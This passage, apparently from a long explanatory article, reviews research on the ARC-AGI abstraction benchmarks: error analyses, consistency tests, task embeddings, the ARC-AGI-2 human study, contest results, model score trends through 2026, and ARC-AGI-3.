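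Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. On a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, GPT-4o failed 44 without descriptions, and 39 of those failures began with a perception error. With descriptions, it failed 37, as perception errors fell to 24 but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Because the classification counts only the first mistake, a perception error can hide a later reasoning error, and some of these hidden errors appeared once the descriptions reduced perception errors.

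These results do not carry over directly to the ARC-AGI-1 scores. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are not reasoning models, and they were given images, whereas o3-preview was given digits and never had to identify a colour. Recognising which digits form an object is still difficult in text. Wang and colleagues count this kind of recognition as perception, but Mitchell's group considers parsing a scene into objects a large part of the abstraction that ARC is supposed to test. The same failure can therefore count as one of perception or abstraction, depending on whose definition is used.

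The size of the output also affects scores on particular concepts. Given the puzzles as text, o3 beat people on ConceptARC's counting puzzles, 80% to 61%, but trailed them 47% to 89% on puzzles that require cleaning up a noisy pattern. Counting answers are often a single short row, while cleanup answers have to reproduce nearly the whole input.

### Ten test inputs for each rule

Testing each rule on more inputs may expose shortcuts that a single test input misses. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator for ConceptARC-like puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They checked by hand that the demonstrations determined each rule. Because the puzzles are new, the models they tested cannot have seen the solutions.

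The best of the models, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one test input in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. For 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved all ten inputs, so most of the tasks can be solved in full.

Errors in drawing the grids could explain part of the drop from 93% to 23%, which otherwise looks like strong evidence of shortcuts. A model that always had the right rule but drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of tasks. The scores alone cannot show how much of the inconsistency comes from partial rules and how much from drawing errors.

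Counting was among the lowest-scoring concepts this time, at 33% for Qwen. The new puzzles usually require the solver to draw the count on top of the input grid, which fits the idea that reproducing a full grid is part of the difficulty.

Mondorf and colleagues then tested whether tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar internal activity in a model. They recorded the activity just after the model had read the demonstrations and compared each task with two others, one with the same operation and one with a different operation. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the task with the same operation was the closer match 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. When they grouped tasks by concept instead of operation, it was 64.5%.

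The model therefore represents how a puzzle's objects change, and does so across puzzles with quite different rules. This is evidence against the idea that models only match surface patterns. But the finding is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin*, by Beger, Ryan Yi and Mitchell, tests five uses of a rule beyond completing a single grid. For task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with red and blue cells, a model would have to:

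1. write a program that adds the correct markings to any grid;
2. judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule;
3. invent a new pair that follows it;
4. repair a pair with a mistake, such as a blue cell with yellow corners;
5. work backwards from a marked grid to a possible input.

Programs check all the answers. The researchers tested five models released in 2026 or shortly before on the 400 public training tasks, mostly at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89% on the ordinary task of producing the output grid. The models passed all five exercises on far fewer tasks, from 21% for MiniMax M2.5 to 58% for Gemini. Claude and Gemini had almost the same ordinary score, but Gemini's rate of passing all five exercises was 21 percentage points higher.

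Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five exercises. A model that passed each one 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models scored 7 to 19 points higher than they would have if their results had been independent, because a task that was easy in one form tended to be easy in the others.

Unreliability explains much of the rest. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different exercises, and in 20.2% when given a single exercise five times. Without the exercise of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures that a varied test finds would also have appeared if the model had answered the same kind of question again.

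The paper also reports that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but made a mistake in another exercise, its program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is close to guaranteed, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The more important finding is that a model could write a correct program for a rule and still make mistakes in other exercises. A person would remember the rule after working it out once, but each exercise took place in a separate session, so the model could not consult the program it had written. It had to work out the rule afresh each time and sometimes came to a different conclusion.

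On 50 new handmade tasks, which the models could not have been trained on, the share of tasks where a model passed all five exercises fell to between 1% and 8%. Two or three team members had tried each task, and the team kept it if at least one produced the right grid. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but not how ordinary people would do on the five exercises, so it is unclear how far below human level these scores are.

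### Separating the rule from its execution

Outsiders can only infer where rule-finding ends and execution begins in commercial models, but they can separate the two in VARC, the small vision network. Like TRM, VARC learns an embedding for each task. Its embedding consists of 512 numbers and is meant to specify which rule the rest of the network should apply. Ordinary test-time training adjusts both the embedding and the rest of the network.

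Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that after this training the embedding contained almost no information about the rule. It often stayed close to its random starting values, and freezing it there barely changed the score. The network could adapt to a puzzle through its other weights, without using the embedding that was designed to hold the rule.

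They then froze the network and trained only the embedding. To test whether the embedding now captured the rule, they gave VARC copies of tasks from its own training and compared the new embeddings with the 400 originals. The matching original was among the five closest in 86% of cases, compared with 6.5% after ordinary test-time training. Memorization of the training tasks could explain this, so they also built a set of simple puzzles with 15 known rules, such as moving a cell left or enlarging it. A simple classifier identified the rule from the new embeddings for all 150 unseen puzzles, compared with 11% after ordinary test-time training.

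With the network frozen, VARC solved 17% of the public evaluation tasks. It expressed each of these tasks entirely through an embedding of 512 numbers, using operations the network already had. VARC's published score with full test-time training is 54.5%, which suggests that the network itself must change for most of the tasks it solves. Deliège and colleagues also report that the embeddings could handle new rules that lay between practised ones, but not rules beyond that range. VARC is tiny and has no language, so this limit may not apply to o3.

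### What Mitchell and Chollet count as abstraction

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) defined abstract reasoning as the ability to induce a rule from limited experience and apply it to new situations, and found that GPT-4 fell far short of people. o3-preview's correct answers could meet this definition if the rules were new to the model. Later studies by Mitchell's group set a higher standard. The rule should use concepts that people would use, such as objects and containment, and it should hold for inputs that defeat a shortcut. The solver should also be able to do more with the rule than complete one grid.

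Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report that o3 was capable of "adapting to tasks it has never encountered before", by which he meant combining small programs it already had into a new one. This is a more modest claim than it sounds, and it does not require the new program to use humanlike concepts. Claude's rule about sorting the rarest colours would qualify, because it combines familiar operations in a way that nobody is likely to have taught the model. Many of the unintended rules that Beger and colleagues collected are of this kind. They support Chollet's claim that reasoning models can assemble something new, even though they are evidence against humanlike abstraction.

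The two views conflict over whether such a rule is good enough. Mitchell's group argues that systems need human concepts to generalize as people do and to explain themselves to people. Chollet's design for ARC lends that argument some support, because he built the test on the knowledge of human infants and offered it in 2019 as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". By that standard, a rule that depends on red being number 2 misses the point of the puzzle even when it produces the right grid.

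## ARC-AGI-2: the same kinds of system on new puzzles

A system that can work out new rules should be able to do so on a different set of puzzles. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. Systems that had solved more than half of ARC-AGI-1 solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, the best model solved 95%.

### How the new puzzles differ

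Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say in *ARC-AGI-2* that they began work on the new test in late 2021, three years before o3. It keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1, with demonstration pairs, ten colours, the same maximum grid size and two attempts, so a solver written for the old test can run on the new one.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks of mixed difficulty and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. According to ARC Prize (2025), the evaluation sets exclude every task that any entry in the 2020 contest solved, because those entries relied mostly on brute-force search. Reviewers also compared the tasks and treated two as duplicates if one program would probably solve both.

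Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have one rule, such as "objects fall down". The new ones tend to combine several, on larger grids with more objects. Chollet and colleagues illustrate four kinds of difficulty:

- **Several rules at once.** In task 898e7135 the solver crops the grid to a framed rectangle, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
- **Steps that build on each other.** In cbebaa4b the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so nobody can place the last object without placing the others.
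- **Rules that depend on context.** In b5ca7ac4 the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.
- **Symbols with a meaning.** In e3721c99 some coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

One could turn task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with the red and blue cells, into a puzzle of the last kind. Each grid would have a small key in one corner showing which colour gets corner markings and which gets side markings, and the key would change from pair to pair. A solver that learned "red gets yellow corners" from the first pair would fail on the second. It would have to use the key in each grid to interpret the other cells.

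On ARC-AGI-1, nobody knew how much of the gap between public and hidden scores came from harder hidden tasks. To address this in ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues divided the tasks among three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

### What the human study measured

To get the human data for that sorting, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Performance had no clear relationship with occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, which suggests that the puzzles don't reward specialist knowledge.

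A candidate task advanced only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. Several percentages from this study now circulate as the human score:

| Figure | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average tester's score, as ARC Prize gave it at launch |
| 62% | Success over all 13,405 attempts at test inputs, including those of tasks that Chollet and colleagues later dropped |
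| 66% | Success over all attempts at test inputs of the final tasks |
| 75% | Each final task's own success rate, averaged over the tasks |
| 100% | The share of final tasks that at least two people solved |

The 66% and the 75% can both be right because the first pools all attempts, while the second averages the success rates of the tasks. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and five solve it. The success rates are 100% and 50%, which average 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, or 58%. Pooling gives more weight to tasks that more people tried, and here those must generally have been the harder ones. The 60% is an early figure that ARC Prize published two months before the last tests.

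A model's score counts every task equally, so the 75% is the human figure most comparable to it. That figure probably overstates human performance a little, because Chollet and colleagues chose the tasks partly by these same results. They also didn't count views of five seconds or less as attempts, so people who gave up that quickly didn't lower the average. A fair range for an ordinary paid tester is 60% to 75%.

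The human score is 100% because a task was included only if at least two people had solved it, so the score is little evidence of how well any one person would do. If eight people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 99% chance that at least two of them will solve it.

ARC Prize presented the new puzzles as about as easy for people as the old ones, comparing the 60% score with 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. LeGris and colleagues' figure for ARC-AGI-1 was 60.2% when people had two attempts instead of three. But ARC Prize's testers earned more than ten times as much as the internet workers in LeGris and colleagues' study and got a reward for every solution, so the similar scores suggest that the new puzzles are harder. They also take longer. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes per task and say that people could often solve the old tasks almost at once. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026),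 ARC Prize's paper on the next version, gives times of 30 seconds for the old tasks and 300 seconds for the new ones.

### Scores in the spring of 2025

The table combines results from ARC Prize's launch announcement, ARC Prize's April test of o3 and the paper by Chollet and colleagues.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) |
| the ARChitects' 2024 system | 56.0% | 2.5% |
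| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| icecuber (2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Every system's score fell to almost zero, including those of the small model that trained on each puzzle and the large ones that reasoned at length. The order within the right-hand column means very little, because a score of 3% on 120 tasks is three or four puzzles, with a standard error of 1.6 points. ARC Prize listed o3-mini at high effort with 0.0% in March, and by May the same model had 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues generally don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful. These results therefore don't show that o3 was better at ARC-AGI-2 than a search program from 2020.

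In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet wrote that the new test might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. No tested version of o3 came near 30%. However, the forecast concerned o3-preview with its thousand attempts per puzzle, and ARC Prize never ran that system on the finished test. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that it might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars a task. This fits the forecast but only weakly supports it, because it is another estimate from the same organisation. The study's averages don't settle the claim about people either, because they describe ordinary people and Chollet was speaking of a smart person.

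### Why the scores might have fallen

The drop in scores seemed to show that success on ARC-AGI-1 had been narrow. If so, o3 and the contest systems had mastered one family of simple grid rules, partly through practice, and had no more general ability to use when the rules changed.

It is also possible that the skill was real but limited. Puzzles with several interacting rules require longer reasoning, have more objects on larger grids, and give a solver more chances to go wrong. A person who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head may fail with five-digit numbers, even if they didn't just memorize the smaller products.

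A third explanation is how the designers chose the puzzles. If designers look for puzzles that current models fail, those models will do badly on them whatever their general ability. This may have happened with ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize says it designed new tasks after studying where reasoning models struggled, and it illustrated the launch with puzzles that none of those models had solved.

The published selection procedure is less adversarial than that suggests. Apart from excluding tasks solved in 2020, Chollet and colleagues describe keeping or dropping tasks only because of human results, duplication or errors. Some tasks came from unused reserves of earlier versions.

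Removing the tasks that brute force could solve must have lowered scores, and the 2020 results allow a rough estimate of how much. If brute force works about as well on the semi-private set as on the private one, the 2020 searches could solve 49 of its tasks, and o3-preview solved at least 27 of the other 51. This change alone should therefore have left the model with a score of at least 50%. For the released o3, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 8%, because its 53% could in principle have consisted almost entirely of tasks that brute force can solve. It is unlikely, though, that it solved all of those tasks and hardly any others.

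The 4% estimate for o3-preview calls for particular caution because ARC Prize derived it from ARC-AGI-1 tasks that it had carried over into ARC-AGI-2. The model had solved three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks overall, so if the 4% is simply the share of carried-over tasks it had solved, nearly all of those tasks were ones it had failed. ARC Prize may have kept them because they were complex. Whatever the reason, the estimate would describe how o3-preview did on the harder ARC-AGI-1 tasks, not on new puzzles.

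Perception probably accounts for part of the drop, since the new grids are larger and Bober-Irizar had found that language models fail more often as grids grow. ARC Prize's observations of failed attempts suggest that models also had trouble with the rules. On symbolic puzzles, models checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and even recognised which elements belonged together, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything. When a task had only one or a few global rules, they could find and apply them consistently. These observations show that some failures involved the rules, but ARC Prize did not report how many.

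The spring tests also didn't show whether more computation would have helped. At medium effort, o3 solved about one more puzzle than at low effort, while its cost per task doubled from $1.22 to $2.52. At high effort, it returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks, and about one of them was correct.

### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize moved its Kaggle competition to ARC-AGI-2 two days after the launch. Each entry had 12 hours on four L4 graphics chips, about $50 of computation, to solve 240 hidden tasks. During the contest, teams saw only their scores on the semi-private set. ARC Prize calculated private scores once, at the end, which prevented the gradual leak of information that had weakened the old private set.

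*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, almost the same as the year before. Again, nobody reached the 85% required for the Grand Prize.

| Place | Team | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% |
| 5 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% |

The leading methods built on those from 2024. NVARC started from the ARChitects' winning system, which used test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic training data and components of the Tiny Recursive Model. NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget built the entry. According to NVIDIA, it used a model with four billion weights, half the size of the ARChitects' 2024 model. Each task cost about 20 cents.

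The ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model, which starts with blank cells and fills them in over several rounds. Unlike their old model, it does not have to follow reading order. It also used the grid's two-dimensional layout and repeatedly revised its own draft. MindsAI kept its pipeline of test-time training and voting. Its additions included tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how a puzzle's text is split into tokens so that the model relies less on any one split.

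The contest scores also help check whether the hidden sets are equally hard. ARC Prize's list of high scores, apparently from the live leaderboard, shows the ARChitects at 16.94% and MindsAI at 15.42%, so they scored 0.4 and 2.8 points lower on the private tasks. Barbadillo scored 5.4 points lower, which could still be due to chance in a set of this size. In 2024, the ARChitects had scored 19 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. Systems with low scores have less room to fall, but the new hidden sets do seem to be about equally hard. Giotto.ai is first on the same list with 27.08% but is not among the winners, perhaps because only teams that published their code could receive a final score.

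Very small networks' scores fell further than the winners' had. The Tiny Recursive Model dropped from 45% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How the commercial models recovered

Scores outside the contest rose faster. In December 2025, ARC Prize said the best commercial model it had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. It had also verified a system by the company Poetiq that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by adding an external refinement loop.

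Vahdati and colleagues list a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think as of February 2026, taken from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The later entries in the table come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | NVARC (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
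| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | not reported |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not reported |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not reported |

ARC Prize's verification programme certifies scores on its official hidden tasks, and an independent academic panel audits the process, so none of these figures relies solely on a developer's own report. Poetiq also claims that its loop worked equally well with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task, but this claim is the company's own.

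The best models passed the human average of 60% to 75% around the start of 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think also cost slightly less than the $17 a task that ARC Prize spent on human testers, although ARC Prize thinks people would do the work for $2 to $5.

Progress within Kaggle's limits has been much slower. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports 31.53% on the contest leaderboard for NVARC's 2025 system combined with Case and Danger's own solver, AlexNot. AlexNot has no neural network and searches for the shortest program that reproduces the demonstrations, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. On its own, it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Case and Danger measured this themselves on tasks that anyone can study, so the result may not carry over to hidden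 ones. If it does, a well-guided search can still solve a fair number of puzzles on a test built to resist brute force. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes 2026 as the last year of the contest on these puzzles, with the Grand Prize going to the top score. ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

### What the recovery adds to the explanation

Later scores show that a shortage of computation during the test was not the main cause of the drop. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the tasks for $0.81 each, ten times o3's score at a third of the price. Extra computation did help once a model was good enough. Poetiq's loop added 23 points without changing the model, though it multiplied the cost by 38. Some of that gain presumably came from the loop's design.

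Scores fell from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 mostly because the tasks are harder, not because ARC Prize built the test around the weaknesses of early reasoning models. If that were the main cause, later models should not show a similar drop. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from July 2026, scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, almost the same as o3's 53.0%. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 10.3%, against 3.0% for o3. The 7-point advantage may mean that the test was slightly unfair to o3, or that the newer model had been trained on the tasks published in 2025. But Flash-Lite still scored 43 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, even though ARC Prize had finished the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles more than a year before the model's release.

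A rough calculation shows how ordinary difficulty could produce so steep a fall. Suppose that solving an ARC-AGI-2 task is like solving five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row without a mistake. A model that solves 53% of the old tasks would then solve:

> 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 4%

The table applies the same calculation to other systems.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Predicted ARC-AGI-2 | Actual ARC-AGI-2 |
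|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.5% | 4% | 10.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 22% | 23.5% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 25% | about 4% (estimate) |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.5% | 51% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 61% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 70% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 75% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 82% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 88% | 92.5% |
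| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 93% | 95.0% |

The number five comes from fitting these scores, not from counting steps in the puzzles, and some models' scores differ from the prediction by about 15 points. Still, one simple assumption reproduces the collapse in scores in 2025 and most of the recovery. A model that fails half the easy puzzles will almost never solve a hard one, and small gains near the top of ARC-AGI-1 become large gains on ARC-AGI-2. o3 could therefore drop from 53% to 3% without having had a special trick for ARC-AGI-1.

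o3-preview is the clear exception. By this calculation it should have scored about 25%, which is what Beam 1.0, a 2026 model from the company Reflection with nearly the same ARC-AGI-1 score, actually achieved. Perhaps o3-preview's training on 300 ARC tasks had raised its old score without making it better at harder puzzles. Or the estimate of 4% may be too low, because ARC Prize derived it from old tasks that the model had mostly failed. Only a run of o3-preview on the finished test could have decided between these.

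The pattern is also evidence against a central claim of Vahdati and colleagues. They find that scores fall by a factor of two to three between the versions for program synthesis, neural networks and hybrids of the two, and infer a fundamental limit in combining rules. But the factor was about 18 for o3, 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1.1 for GPT-5.6. A constant loss across all methods would suggest a common barrier, but a harder test of much the same ability would produce a loss that shrinks as models improve.

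They also suspect that higher spending on commercial models merely hides the gap, since contest entries scored so much lower. Cost cannot be the whole reason. Gemini 3 Pro by itself cost only four times as much per task as NVARC and scored 7 points higher, while the later leaders scored 60 to 70 points higher than NVARC. Kaggle's rules limit model size as well as spending. Entries must run offline on four modest chips, and a model that fits on them cannot contain what the largest models have learned.

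Training on similar tasks remains the hardest explanation to rule out. ARC Prize suspects that ARC material in the training data of recent models helps them on both versions, and the close matching of the public and hidden sets may have made this worse. Using tasks of the same kind and difficulty makes scores on the two sets comparable, but it also makes the public tasks better preparation for the hidden ones. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues warn that if the two sets are too similar, a model can overfit the test without memorizing any hidden tasks. They could not say how large the effect was. They judged that reaching 85% was by then mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing it as cheaply as the prize requires still needed new ideas.

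### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the old format with turn-based games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a level is scored by dividing the human number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore earns 1%. No model reached 1% at launch. The best score was 0.37% in the first edition of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, in a revision the following month. With a hand-made harness, the program that connects a model to the game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Six months later, a general-purpose harness also made a large difference.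 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the second setup, at its maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's results page lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly does not.
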